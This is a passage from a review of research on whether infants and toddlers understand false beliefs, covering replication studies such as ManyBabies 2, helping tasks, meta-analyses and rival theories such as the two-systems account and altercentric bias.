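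Kampis and colleagues therefore concluded that their result was not evidence against belief attribution in toddlers, but that the 2007 result should no longer count as evidence for it. In the original sample, 20 of 31 children had passed the familiarisation test. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time, so many of those children may not have been anticipating anything either.

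Luck is a less convincing explanation for the 17 correct looks out of 20 that followed. Nor can the original result be explained by a habit found in the replication, where children tended to look at the same side in the test as in the film before it. The children who passed in the original study had all just looked to the right, so this habit would have made them wrong when the woman missed the move, yet 8 of the 10 children in that condition were correct. Still, a much larger sample watching almost identical films produced nothing like the original score, and a sample of 20 is a poor basis for choosing between explanations.

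It is unclear why so few toddlers looked ahead. The films may have seemed dull by 2019, or toddlers may have expected the reach without looking ahead. In a 2016 study by Wang and Leslie, even adults did not look where a mistaken agent was about to search if the object was still in the other box. Adults surely know where such an agent will go, so where they looked can't have reflected what they predicted.

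Kampis and colleagues limited their conclusion to this version of the task at this age. Other versions, including Senju's blindfold experiment and several studies of apes, need their own replications.

### Twelve belief trials per child

A single glance is a poor measure of what one child expects. In 2017, Charlotte Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues published a task with many trials, in which an animal follows a mouse into a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. On average, the anticipatory looks of 57 three- and four-year-olds matched the animal's false belief 54% of the time, slightly but reliably above chance.

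Kaltefleiter, Schuwerk and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence for goal- and mixed evidence for false belief-based action prediction*, showed the same films to 185 children at up to three ages. In ten familiarisation trials, the animal saw where the mouse hid and followed it. In the twelve false-belief trials, the mouse changed boxes and then left the scene. The animal saw the change of boxes in only half of these trials, and it never saw the mouse leave. The table gives the average of two scores, one for the child's first look and one for the exit the child looked at longer.

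| Age | Children | Familiarisation | Animal saw the mouse change boxes | Animal missed the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 months | 173 | 71% | 60% | 42% |
| 36 months | 142 | 69% | 57% | 43% |
| 52 months | 71 | 70% | 55% | 45% |

These children did anticipate the animal's action when it knew where the mouse was, so their failures in the false-belief trials are more informative than those of Kampis's two-year-olds. They scored above chance when the animal had seen the change and below chance when it had not. At every age, the two scores averaged 50% or 51%.

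This is what we would expect if children simply looked towards the mouse's last hiding place. If they did so 60% of the time, they would score 60% when the animal thought the mouse was there and 40% when it did not. The observed scores at 27 months were 60% and 42%, and the scores at later ages fit just as well. Kaltefleiter and colleagues also found that children looked longer at the last hiding place whatever the animal had seen.

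They considered another explanation, that the trials in which the animal misses the change demand too much memory. A child has to remember where the animal last saw the mouse while the mouse moves again, and might wrongly remember the animal as having seen that move too, which would explain a score below chance. But performance on these trials did not reliably improve between the ages of two and four, even though memory improves a good deal over that period.

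One finding suggests that the task does measure something about beliefs. At 52 months, children who scored higher on trials where the animal had seen the change also tended to do better on spoken false-belief tasks. The correlation was modest (0.29, with 57 children), and there was none on trials where the animal had missed the change. Over longer periods, one research group found that anticipatory looks at 18 months predicted answers to spoken tasks at four years, but a 2020 study by Diane Poulin-Dubois and others found no such link from infancy to ages four and five.

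### ManyBabies 2

After many conflicting results, the ManyBabies consortium started with a simpler question than false belief. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people look differently when an agent knows where something is than when it doesn't. The team included Renée Baillargeon and researchers who had failed to replicate the earlier findings.

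A new animation shows a bear chasing a mouse. The mouse runs into an opaque tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, comes out of one of its two exits and hides in the box beside it. The bear watches, follows the mouse into the tunnel, comes out at the same exit and knocks on the box. The mouse jumps out, and the two play briefly. Viewers saw this four times, with the mouse hiding on different sides. While the bear was in the tunnel, an eye tracker or webcam recorded which exit viewers looked at first and how they divided their looking time between the two exits.

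In the test, the mouse hid in one box and then moved to the other. In the knowledge condition, the bear left briefly while the mouse was in the first box and returned in time to see it change boxes. In the ignorance condition, the bear saw the mouse enter the tunnel, then left, and came back only after the mouse was in the second box. The bear then went into the tunnel, and the picture froze for four seconds. Each person saw one trial of each kind, but the main analysis used only each person's first trial.

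An ignorant bear in this film has no false belief, because it never saw the mouse enter either box and has no reason to favor one. It would have a false belief if it saw the mouse hide in the first box but missed the move to the second. The researchers planned to run that experiment later if viewers could tell knowledge from ignorance.

If viewers track what the bear knows, they should look towards the mouse's exit more often when the bear has seen the mouse's last move. Unlike the ball in the 2007 study, the mouse stayed in its box, so it might attract glances in either condition. The comparison accounts for this because it depends only on the difference between the conditions.

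#### Results from toddlers and adults

The final sample included 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months from 37 laboratories and 703 adults from 34 laboratories. The teams excluded 36% of the toddlers and 13% of the adults they had tested. Both groups anticipated the bear's exit in the last familiarisation trial (Bayes factor above 1,000). Earlier films had been less successful at getting toddlers to anticipate.

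The percentages below are estimates from the team's statistical models for the first test trial. The Bayes factors are for a difference in either direction.

| Group and measure | Bear knew where the mouse was | Bear did not know | Bayes factor for a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, first looks to the mouse's exit | 62% | 40% | Above 1,000 |
| Adults, looking time at the mouse's exit | 58% | 38% | Above 1,000 |
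| Toddlers, first looks to the mouse's exit | 57% | 69% | 2.4 |
| Toddlers, looking time at the mouse's exit | 56% | 66% | 21.2 |

Adults looked in clearly different places in the two conditions. When the bear was ignorant, they looked more at the empty box's exit, as if they expected the bear to go the wrong way. An ignorant bear could just as well guess correctly, so that expectation isn't strictly logical, but the adults were at least taking account of what the bear had seen.

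Toddlers looked mostly towards the mouse in both conditions, and more so when the bear didn't know where it was, which is the opposite of the predicted difference. The evidence for this opposite difference was strong for looking time. First looks differed in the same direction, but the evidence was weak (Bayes factor of 2.4). The researchers found no good evidence that older toddlers, or those who had anticipated well during familiarisation, came closer to the predicted pattern.

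#### What might explain the reversal

The team offered several explanations but called them all speculation after the fact. One was that toddlers in the ignorance condition may have forgotten the first box and looked more at the second, because more time passed between the mouse's first hiding and the test. If so, older toddlers should have been less affected, because they remember more, but they weren't.

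The knowledge condition may also have been too complicated, because toddlers had to keep track of the bear leaving and coming back while the mouse was changing places. Adults looked back and forth between the bear and the mouse about twice as often as toddlers did while the mouse changed boxes, and adults did so more when the bear was watching. Toddlers mostly watched the mouse, so they may have missed what the bear saw. The ignorance condition was confusing in a different way, because the bear's back stayed visible after it had left, and toddlers had to work out that it couldn't see the mouse.

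Boredom may explain the weak anticipation in the knowledge condition. To a toddler, this was the fifth time that the bear had watched the mouse hide and gone after it. According to the team's model, correct first looks had fallen from about 75% in the first familiarisation trial to 61% in the fourth. At that rate, the next figure would have been about 55%, close to the 57% observed. The looking-time figures follow the same trend. The ignorance condition was different enough to revive toddlers' interest, and they may then have looked at the mouse's exit because that was where the mouse was. This would explain the reversal even if toddlers had not noticed the bear's ignorance.

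The most generous explanation is that the toddlers understood more than the adults appeared to. They may have realised that the bear didn't know where to go and that the mouse was aware of this. They might then have watched the mouse's exit because they expected the mouse to signal to the bear and keep the game going. Nothing in the data directly supports this. The researchers suggest testing it with characters that are less friendly to each other, since a mouse that is really trying to escape has no reason to reveal where it is.

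The results don't support the claim that toddlers' glances reflect what an agent knows, but they also don't show that toddlers can't tell knowledge from ignorance. The team had said before collecting the data that a negative result would leave that question open. They had made the films complicated on purpose, so that a later false-belief version could use the same events.

The manuscript appeared as a preprint in 2025, and neither a journal version nor the planned false-belief experiment seems to have followed. The team considers adults ready for that experiment but recommends starting toddlers on simpler films, in which the bear stays in view and either watches the mouse, falls asleep or has its line of sight blocked. A related project is already testing whether toddlers look longer, or their pupils widen, after an agent acts in a way that doesn't fit what it knows.

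## Toddlers helping someone who holds a false belief

Most of the evidence on false belief so far depends on where infants look or for how long. In *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm*, Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009) instead recorded how toddlers acted. Toddlers readily help adults who are struggling, but to help properly they have to work out what the adult wants, which can depend on what the adult believes.

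### A caterpillar and two locked boxes

A woman taught each child to open and lock two boxes with a wooden pin. A man then came in with a stuffed caterpillar, played with it excitedly for about 90 seconds and put it in one of the boxes. In the false-belief condition, he left to fetch his keys. While he was gone, the woman invited the child to "play a trick" on him, sneaked the caterpillar into the other box and locked both. In the true-belief condition, he stayed and watched her move it. In both conditions, he then went to the empty box where he had put the caterpillar and tugged at the lid. When it didn't open, he sat down between the boxes, looking puzzled and disappointed. The child could then open either box.

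If the man missed the switch, he probably wants the caterpillar, so a helpful child should fetch it from the other box. If he saw the switch, he knows the box is empty and must want to open it for some other reason, so the child should open it for him. The experiment needs this second condition to check whether toddlers go to the box with the caterpillar just because they like toys.

| Age | Fetched the toy when he had missed the switch | Fetched the toy when he had seen it |
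|---|---|---|
| 2½ years | 10 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| 18 months | 18 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| 16 months | 20 of 25 | 11 of 25 |

Chance alone would produce each of these differences less than 1 time in 100. But the researchers tested 219 infants for the two younger groups and excluded 44 who did not help at all, 32 who helped only with a parent's assistance, and 43 for fussiness, mistakes in the procedure and similar reasons. Including the 32 who had a parent's assistance made little difference to the results.

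The 16-month-olds chose about equally between the boxes when the man had seen the switch. Buttelmann and colleagues suggested that the infants might have found the toy hard to resist. Allen (2015), in *How to help*, points out that if the task measures belief, this result implies that infants understand false beliefs before true ones, the reverse of what most theories predict. He thinks the toy may simply have attracted the infants. That could explain why many fetched it in both conditions, but not why more did so when the man had been away during the switch.

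### Ignorance, tricks and a third box

A child might realise only that the man doesn't know where the caterpillar is. Buttelmann and colleagues replied that such a child would have no reason to fetch the toy, since nothing would connect the man's tugging at the box with the caterpillar. But the child has just watched him enjoy the toy, and a child who thinks that he likes it and doesn't know where it is already has a good reason to fetch it.

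The older children's behaviour supports this objection. Seven of the 12 two-and-a-half-year-olds in the false-belief condition tried to tell the man where the toy was before or while he tried to open the box, compared with one of the 12 in the other condition. Allen argues that they must already have assumed he wanted the toy, so they can't have inferred it from his failure to open the box. The trick, which the woman played only in the false-belief condition, may have given them the idea, since when people hide something as a game, somebody usually comes to look for it.

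Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues (2018), in *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind*, repeated the original experiment with Buttelmann's advice and then tested a similar explanation. They proposed that the children were teleologists, who consider what would make the situation better rather than what the adult believes. In the false-belief condition, the adult interrupts her game with the toy, so the child expects her to return to it. In the true-belief condition, she watches calmly while someone else moves the toy, as if she had lost interest in it or it wasn't hers.

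In the replication, 13 of 14 children between 20 and 32 months old fetched the toy when the adult had missed the switch, and 8 of 14 did so when she had seen it. The 13 include two who opened the empty box, gleefully showed her it was empty and then fetched the toy. Even with these two counted as successes, chance would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time, and the Bayes factor of 2.8 in favour of the original effect is inconclusive. The replication matched the original false-belief result well, but most children in the true-belief condition seemed not to know what the adult wanted.

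The second experiment added a third box that had never held the toy. In the new false-belief condition, the adult missed the switch as before but then tried to open this third box. She had no reason to think her toy was in it. On Buttelmann's account, children should conclude that she wants something else and help her open it. Priewasser and colleagues predicted that children would still fetch the toy. Of the 24 children who chose either the third box or the box containing the toy, 18 fetched the toy.

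A Bayesian analysis favoured a no-preference model over Buttelmann's prediction by more than 1,000 to 1, but the test was too harsh. The researchers took that prediction from the 2009 true-belief condition, where 30 of 37 toddlers had helped with the box the adult was trying, whereas only 6 of 14 did so in their own replication. A better comparison is with children who saw the adult try the third box after she had watched the switch. Significantly fewer of them fetched the toy, although she had the same reason to think that the third box was empty, so her belief about that box can't explain the difference.

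The result with the third box counts against the inference Buttelmann and colleagues described, in which children use an adult's false belief to work out why she is trying to open a box. It doesn't show that the children ignored her belief. A child could understand that the adult was wrong about where her toy was and decide to correct her, whatever she was doing at the time.

Here too, children may be responding to the agent's ignorance rather than to a false belief. Barone, Wenzel and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?*, using an older task that records both where children look and what they do before an agent acts. The 81 children, who were three years and four months old on average, responded differently to an agent with a true belief and one with a false belief. They mostly did not respond differently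 to an agent with a false belief and an ignorant one.

### Other attempts to repeat the result

In a larger test, researchers gave their own version of the caterpillar task to 41 eighteen-month-olds and then to a sample of 97, with 33 more infants in a true-belief condition. Neither experiment reproduced the 2009 result. If 72% of 18-month-olds fetched the toy for a mistaken adult, as in the original study, a sample of 97 would show a preference for it more than 99% of the time. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the failure, though differences in procedure could still matter. Powell and colleagues got results like the original with 18-month-olds, but they ran only one of the two critical conditions, so they could not rule out that the infants simply liked the toy.

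Buttelmann, Over and colleagues (2014) found evidence that infants understand beliefs in a task that did not involve moving a toy between boxes. Eighteen-month-olds learned that boxes for toy blocks contained blocks. An adult then reached for one of these boxes that held a spoon instead, and whether infants gave her a block or a spoon depended on whether she knew about the spoon. Perner and Ruffman's rule that people search where they last saw something doesn't predict this difference.

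A related task has replicated less well. In a 2010 experiment by Victoria Southgate and two colleagues, someone swapped the objects in two boxes, and an adult then pointed to one box and asked for the object in it. If she had missed the swap, 17-month-olds tended to fetch the object from the other box, as if they understood which one she meant. Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in two laboratories with infants of the same age and could not reproduce the result. They also found no evidence of false-belief understanding when they adapted the task for two-year-olds.

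### Warning an adult before she makes a mistake

In the caterpillar task, the child responds to a mistake that the adult has already made. Knudsen and Liszkowski (2012), in *18-Month-Olds Predict Specific Action Mistakes Through Attribution of False Belief, Not Ignorance*, tested whether toddlers would warn someone before she made a mistake. A woman played with a toy in two containers, left it in one and went out. While she was away, a second woman moved the toy to the other container and then took it away in her pocket. She also put something disgusting, such as a crumpled green tissue, in each container. The first woman had earlier touched the same kind of thing and said "Yak!" When the first woman came back, she walked slowly along a roped-off path, which gave the infant about 30 seconds to point.

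The toy was gone, as in the 2007 films with the puppet bear. An infant who realized only that the woman didn't know where the toy was therefore had no reason to warn her about one container in particular. An infant who understood her false belief should point to the container where she had left the toy. Each experiment included 19 infants, who took part in up to four trials each.

| What the woman thought | Points per trial to the first container | Points per trial to the other | Infants who pointed more to the first | Infants who pointed more to the other |
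|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her toy was in the first container | 0.71 | 0.41 | 12 | 1 |
| The same, with her actions at the two containers better matched | 0.38 | 0.18 | 9 | 2 |
| She didn't know where the toy was | 0.44 | 0.46 | 4 | 6 |

In the last experiment, which tested ignorance, the woman handed the toy to her colleague before leaving, and infants warned her about both containers equally. This is good evidence against the idea that infants only notice ignorance, though the samples were small. The procedure was closest to that of the second experiment, and chance would produce a difference as large as the one between these two experiments in how many infants favoured each container about 8% of the time. If the first two experiments are combined, the figure is about 1%. On the first trial alone, the infants who pointed split 7 to 4 and 5 to 3 in favour of the expected container, which is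 weak evidence either way.

The woman ended every trial by reaching into the first container, so infants could have learned to point there. But their preference did not grow over the trials, and infants in the ignorance group did not develop one. The search rule is harder to exclude, because it also predicts that infants would warn her about the first container when she had left the toy there and show no preference when she had given it to someone else.

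### Choosing between two rabbits

Woo and Elizabeth Spelke tested whether 15-month-olds consider a helper's false belief when they judge the helper. In a puppet show, a bear repeatedly chose one of two toys, each in its own box, while two rabbits watched. A pair of hands then swapped the toys. When the bear returned, one rabbit opened the box that now held the bear's favourite toy, and the other opened the box that used to hold it. The first rabbit was being helpful if the rabbits had seen the swap, but if they had missed it, the second was presumably trying to help, although the bear got the wrong toy.

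In the first experiment, 17 of 22 toddlers reached for the rabbit that opened the correct box when both rabbits had seen the swap. When neither had seen it, 19 of 24 reached for the rabbit that opened the wrong one. The second experiment took place over video calls, so Woo and Spelke measured looking instead of reaching. The 48 toddlers spent 58% of their looking time on the well-meaning rabbit when the rabbits knew about the swap and 57% when they did not.

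Toddlers might have preferred the mistaken rabbit only because it opened the same box as the bear had earlier. In the third experiment, which tested this possibility, the rabbits saw the toys change places but missed a second swap that put them back. A rabbit that meant to help now had to open a box the bear had never tried. The 24 toddlers still looked at this rabbit more, 58% of the time. When Woo and Spelke showed similar films to six- and seven-year-olds, nearly all said the uninformed rabbits would look in the wrong box, and the children tended to judge the well-meaning one more favourably.

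These experiments, which included 118 toddlers, are among the better evidence for early belief understanding. Woo and Spelke registered their methods in advance, and swapping the toys twice ruled out a preference for imitators as the explanation. Heyes's suggestion that an agent's return makes infants forget a recent move doesn't easily explain the results, because toddlers could see which toy was in each box once a rabbit had opened it. But toddlers could still have used the search rule to work out where a helpful rabbit would go. The results also depend on toddlers preferring helpers, and ManyBabies 4, which used a hill display, did not find that preference in younger infants.

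Woo and Spelke suggest that toddlers track an agent's beliefs more readily when the agent's action affects someone else, which might explain why experiments with a lone agent have often failed. They had not tested this directly. A direct test would use the same swap and boxes in two versions, with the agent searching for its own benefit in one and for the bear's benefit in the other.

### From encoding a goal to acting on it

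A simpler kind of help involves no false belief. If a woman has repeatedly chosen a ball over a bear, and both are now out of her reach, a child can help by handing her the ball. Hobbs and Spelke (2015), in *Goal attributions and instrumental helping at 14 and 24 months of age*, tested whether toddlers do this. They first showed 18 fourteen-month-olds a version of Woodward's two-toy experiment. The toddlers looked longer when the woman reached for the new toy, so they had evidently encoded which toy she was after.

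Other toddlers saw the same reaches, but afterwards the woman could neither see nor reach either toy. She held out her hand and asked, "Can you help me?" Each child had four chances to give her a toy, and there were 18 children in each group.

| Age | Reaches they had seen | Trials on which they gave the toy she had chosen | Trials on which they gave the other toy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3 | 1.28 | 1.61 |
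| 14 months | 6 to 12 | 1.83 | 1.28 |
| 24 months | 3 | 2.78 | 1.56 |

The 14-month-olds usually gave her something, so they understood that she wanted help, but they did not reliably choose the right toy. Two-year-olds did, though not on their first attempt. The difference between the ages is less clear than it looks, because 14-month-olds who had seen more reaches leaned towards the right toy, and the gap between them and the two-year-olds could easily be due to chance.

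In a final experiment, the woman could see the toys and stretched towards one as she asked for help. Now 36 fourteen-month-olds gave her that toy more often than the other, and did so about equally whether or not she had chosen it before. Hobbs and Spelke concluded that toddlers this young help based on what a person is doing now, not what she did earlier. The comparison with her earlier choice is weak evidence for that, since an adult would also hand her whatever she was reaching for. But the experiment shows that the toddlers were willing to give her what she wanted, and that they hadn't simply preferred to see her with a different toy.

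An infant only needs to compare a reach with the earlier ones to notice that it goes to the wrong toy. But a toddler who has no reach to follow can help only by recalling what the woman chose, assuming that she still wants it and adopting the goal of getting it for her. Hobbs and Spelke couldn't tell which of these steps was missing. Fourteen-month-olds may not expect people to keep wanting the same thing, may not understand that helping means serving someone else's goal, or may be unable to use what they remember when deciding what to do.

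The caterpillar task requires the same steps and one more. If the man saw the switch, the child can join in with what he is doing, as 14-month-olds do when someone stretches for a toy, but if he missed it, the child must disregard what he is doing because of something that happened earlier. If the ability to act on a remembered goal is still developing between 14 and 24 months, toddlers could fail this task even if they have some idea of belief, and small changes in how clearly the adult's behaviour suggests his goal might change the results at 18 months.

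It also means that a child who passes a looking task won't necessarily pass a helping task. Poulin-Dubois and Yott (2018), in *Probing the depth of infants' theory of mind*, gave the same 18-month-olds both kinds of task and found that they did not perform consistently across the two.

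## Rival explanations of the false-belief findings

Hannes Rakoczy points out that children begin to solve spoken false-belief tasks with very different stories at around the same age, four, and that their scores on these tasks correlate, which is a good reason to think the tasks measure one ability. Infants' results on different tasks don't correlate in this way. Poulin-Dubois and Yott's 18-month-olds performed inconsistently across looking and helping tasks. Powell and colleagues found an apparent link between looking and helping in their first sample, but not in their second. In the first, the 13 infants who had "helped" an adult open an empty box also looked longer when an actor searched where she had left her toy (21.8 seconds) than when she searched where it really was (14.2 seconds), so they seemed to fail both tests. In the second, 22 such infants looked about equally long in both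 cases (15.1 and 15.4 seconds). Kulke, Von Duhn and colleagues (2018) also found no correlations among four anticipatory-looking tasks.

### Adding up the studies

Kulke and Rakoczy (2018), in *Implicit Theory of Mind*, looked for unpublished replications by emailing a survey to about 3,700 members of a developmental psychology mailing list and to 17 colleagues. They added published studies and classified the replications of eleven tasks as successes, partial successes or failures. They found many results that a literature search would miss, but some were preliminary, and they did not estimate effect sizes. They also excluded studies that tested only whether people distinguish knowledge from ignorance.

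A 2019 meta-analysis pooled 56 false-belief conditions with 1,469 infants under two. Correct responses were about 1.76 times as likely as incorrect ones, or roughly 64% of the total. But the odds of success fell by about 10% with each later year of publication, and small or negative effects seemed to be missing from the literature. Infants did well in looking-time tasks, though that may partly reflect who ran them. By one count, 11 of the 15 looking-time papers on false belief came from Baillargeon and her former students.

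Holland and Phillips (2020), in *A theoretically driven meta-analysis of implicit theory of mind studies*, compared original studies with direct replications to see whether tests of knowledge replicate better than tests of belief. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a perfect association, the average effect in belief tests fell from 0.49 in the originals to 0.14 in the replications, while the average in knowledge tests fell only from 0.42 to 0.36.

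This is weaker evidence than it looks that infants track knowledge and not belief, because 15 of the 23 knowledge tests in the data used a task in which adults count dots while a cartoon figure sees either the same dots or fewer. Only two infant tasks contributed tests of both knowledge and belief, and in both the figure for knowledge was lower. Replications of Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment averaged 0.27 for knowledge and 0.39 for belief. The helping task with the locked boxes, which Holland and Phillips left out of their main analysis because of its confounds, gave −0.25 for knowledge and 0.21 for belief.

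### The 2018 exchange

In 2018, the journal *Cognitive Development* devoted a special issue to replications, many of them unsuccessful. Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate (2018) responded in *Invited Commentary* that more than 30 reports, using 11 methods, had found false-belief understanding in children between 6 and 36 months. They attributed many of the failures to changes in procedure, and others to unmotivated or inattentive children. Fifteen researchers, including Poulin-Dubois and Rakoczy, replied in *Do infants understand false beliefs?* that nobody knows yet. Another of the fifteen was Ulf Liszkowski, whose own study of toddlers' warnings had supported early belief understanding.

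Much of the argument was about details. Baillargeon thought that infants in some failed looking-time studies could not form an expectation because the actor had hidden the toy in both boxes during the early trials. Poulin-Dubois and colleagues pointed out that the actor in Träuble's successful study had done the same. In another failed study, by Sebastian Dörrenberg and two colleagues, the test lasted a fixed time. Baillargeon's side re-analysed only the first ten seconds and found that infants seemed to follow the agent's false belief. But the same analysis found no effect when the agent's belief was true, with only 14 of 26 infants looking longer at the unexpected action.

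Buttelmann objected that in one failed version of his helping task, the children sat so close to the boxes that they may have grabbed at one impulsively. When the experimenters moved the boxes slightly further away, the proportion who fetched the toy rose from 37% to 58%. This gave his objection some support, but 58% was not reliably above chance.

The critics' best argument is that agreement among the 30 reports is only weak convergence, because publication bias can produce positive results across separate studies with different methods. Convergence would be stronger if children who passed one task tended to pass the others, but the few studies that had checked for this found no such tendency. Baillargeon and her co-authors were right, though, that some of the tasks fail to elicit the behaviour they depend on. Southgate later helped to show this for her own films, when toddlers did not anticipate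 where the actor would reach even when the actor knew where the object was.

### Understanding hidden by the task

Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010), in *False-belief understanding in infants*, argue that infants already understand false beliefs, and that direct questions hide this by also requiring the child to select a response. Alan Leslie and the philosopher Peter Carruthers also think the understanding comes early.

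Wang and Leslie, in *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?*, describe two mental processes that might explain how children attribute beliefs. Suppose a woman left a ball in the left-hand box and a child has since seen it move to the right-hand one. The first process generates two candidates for her belief, "left" and "right". The second selects between them, and by default it selects the child's own belief, because other people's everyday beliefs are usually true. To select "left", the child has to suppress that default. This should be easier if somebody has taken the ball away, since the child then has no firm belief about where it is.

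A study of preschoolers' reaction times supports the idea. The children took longer to answer questions about false beliefs than about true ones, even when they got the false-belief question wrong and so gave the same answer to both. Apparently they were doing something extra before they settled on the wrong box. But three-year-olds usually give their wrong answers promptly and with great confidence, which is odd if they have the right answer in mind and can't express it.

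Wang and Leslie also found the bias in the glances of preschoolers and adults, so nonverbal tasks do not avoid the problem. This makes it hard to explain how Onishi and Baillargeon's 15-month-olds succeeded when the toy was still in the other box. The hardest result to explain comes from Kaltefleiter's tunnel study, in which the mouse left the scene. Its absence should have made the task easier, yet children still scored below chance when the cat chasing the mouse had not seen it change boxes.

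### Knowledge before belief

Jonathan Phillips and others argue that people track knowledge before they track belief, and more easily. Linguists call knowledge factive because nobody can know something that isn't true. An infant who tracks only whether someone knows where the toy is therefore needs just one picture of the world, along with which parts of it the other person has missed. To attribute a false belief, the infant needs a second picture that contradicts the first.

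If infants track only knowledge, they should expect a well-informed agent to go to the right place and have no expectation about a mistaken one. Powell and colleagues think this explains their null results with looking times. Noticing ignorance could also be enough for their helping task, in which 59 of 94 infants fetched the toy. In a third task, an adult returned for a toy that someone had moved. Sixteen two-year-olds told or showed him its location an average of 2.16 times per trial if he had missed the move and 0.97 times if he had watched it. For 16 three-year-olds, the figures were 1.53 and 0.72. Children can do this task without working out where he thinks the toy is.

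Toddlers also seem to learn words for mental states early. Zimmer reports that 27-month-olds already distinguish "know" from "think" in where they look, with a preference for "know". But they may only have noticed that a speaker who says "know" sounds surer.

Around age four, when children begin to pass false-belief tasks, they begin to fail control tasks in which the agent's belief is true. Schidelko and Rakoczy (2025), in *Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?*, tested two explanations against each other. The first is that four-year-olds still don't reason about beliefs, but follow the rule that people who can see get things right and people who can't see get things wrong. With two boxes, getting it wrong means choosing the empty one, so this rule gives the correct answer to a false-belief question. The second is that the children understand belief, but are confused by being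 asked something so obvious.

The knowledge account may overstate or understate what toddlers can do. After the negative result of ManyBabies 2, there is no solid demonstration that toddlers track even knowledge. But Knudsen and Liszkowski's warning experiments suggest that toddlers do more than notice ignorance, if the result holds up in a large sample.

### Two systems

Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed in 2009 that people have two systems for dealing with beliefs. The early system works without language or much mental effort, and some other animals share it. It tracks "registrations", which link an agent to an object and the place where the agent last encountered it, rather than beliefs themselves. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes this as tracking a belief in a limited way, without connecting it to the agent's other mental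 states. The later system represents beliefs fully and develops from about age four, as language and self-control improve.

A registration records which object is where, but not how the agent thinks of it. If infants rely on registrations, they should pass tests in which someone is wrong about an object's location, but fail tests in which someone mistakes one object for another. The penguin experiment tested the second kind of mistake, and 18-month-olds seemed to pass. But when Jason Low and Katheryn Edwards showed adults the same events, even those who expected the right outcome explained it by the kind of object the agent wanted, rather than by confusion about which penguin was which. Infants might have passed for a similar reason.

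The early system is supposed to stay active in adults, so the account also depends on adult evidence, which has weakened. When Kulke, Von Duhn and colleagues repeated four anticipatory-looking tasks with the original films, only one replicated reliably, and it stopped doing so once they removed its confounds. That task came from a study by Low and Watts, who had claimed to find the limits of an efficient early system. In a follow-up, *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated*, Kulke, Johannsen and Rakoczy (2019) found no clear evidence that people track beliefs spontaneously, but their new control conditions did not clearly explain away the earlier successes either.

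### Rules, records and a toy crane

The simplest accounts, such as Perner and Ruffman's search rule and Heyes's explanation by novelty and forgetting, both discussed earlier, don't involve beliefs or registrations. Josef Perner and Johannes Roessler later gave a fuller account, in which infants keep a record of what each person has done and seen. When the person comes back, the record becomes active again, and infants expect her to carry on where she left off. On their account, infants don't think of her as having reasons. Three-year-olds do look for reasons, but only in the facts. When they say that Maxi will go to the green cupboard, they are right, in their view, that he has a good reason to go there, because his chocolate is inside.

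Kimberly Burnside, Diane Poulin-Dubois and a colleague ran a control close to the inanimate one Heyes had recommended, replacing the woman in Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment with a toy crane. Infants showed the same pattern of looking as in the original. Adults who saw the display did not attribute beliefs to the crane.

Poulin-Dubois and colleagues accept that this result has two readings. The looking times may never have had anything to do with belief, or infants may attribute beliefs to far too many things. The second reading is more plausible than it sounds, because infants readily attribute goals to boxes and circles. Testing between the two would require a version in which the crane moves in a way that infants have been shown not to treat as goal-directed.

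Low-level accounts have most difficulty with Senju's blindfold study, which still needs a large replication.

### Remembering what others saw

Victoria Southgate has proposed that young infants don't have to keep track of two perspectives, because the other person's overrides their own. Infants remember what they see together with someone better than what they see alone. On this account, if a woman watches a ball go behind one screen but misses its move to another, a young infant will misremember the ball as being behind the first. The infant could then correctly predict where the woman will search without realizing she is wrong. Southgate calls this an altercentric bias, the reverse of an egocentric one, and thinks it helps babies who can't yet explore to learn from people who can. The bias should fade as infants become aware of themselves as separate people.

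Manea, Kampis and colleagues (2023), in *An initial but receding altercentric bias in preverbal infants' memory*, tested this with 351 infants. A conveyor belt carried a ball behind one screen and then behind another, and an onlooker saw only the first move. One screen then dropped to reveal an empty space. Eight-month-olds looked longer when this was where the onlooker had seen the ball go, but twelve-month-olds did not. However, even in the baseline condition, which had no onlooker, the evidence that eight-month-olds remembered the ball's last location was only just reliable in one version of the experiment and not reliable in another.

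Tebbe, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months But Correct Object Memory*, instead measured pupils, which widen with surprise or effort. When the onlooker had missed the move, nine-month-olds' pupils widened by 1.5% on average if the object came out of its real hiding place and by 0.1% if it came out of the old one (Bayes factor 15.7). Seeing the object come out of its real hiding place seemed to surprise them. At 18 months, the pattern briefly reversed, and children looked in anticipation to the real hiding place whatever the onlooker had seen. In every version, a curtain hid the onlooker for a time and rose at the same moment, so her return alone can't explain the error at nine months.

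Two studies with different measures make this one of the better-supported ideas about the first year, but it explains little about false-belief tasks. Most of those tasks involve children of 15 months or older, when the bias has apparently gone. The infants' memory errors also didn't help them predict anyone's actions. In a second set of films, the onlooker reached for the object. When she had seen it move, nine-month-olds' pupils widened more, for about half a second, if she reached for the empty place than if she reached for the object's new location. When she had missed the move, their pupils showed no difference between the two reaches. The knowledge account predicts this pattern. By 18 months, the pupil difference had also disappeared.

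If infants have this bias, they should also remember a move especially well when the onlooker watches it with them. Neither study found clear evidence that they did. Tebbe and colleagues suggest that infants may care less about where an object is when nobody is about to use it.

### Belief understanding that starts in interaction

Moll, Ni and Stekeler-Weithofer (2022), in *Ontogenetic steps of understanding beliefs*, argue that children first grasp beliefs in practice, while dealing with someone who has missed something. Like Michael Tomasello, they think human infants' social skills mainly serve cooperation. On their account, a toddler can help, warn or understand a misinformed partner without realising that the partner's view of the world is false. From about age four, children can step back and compare that view with the facts, which lets them say what anyone in that position would do.

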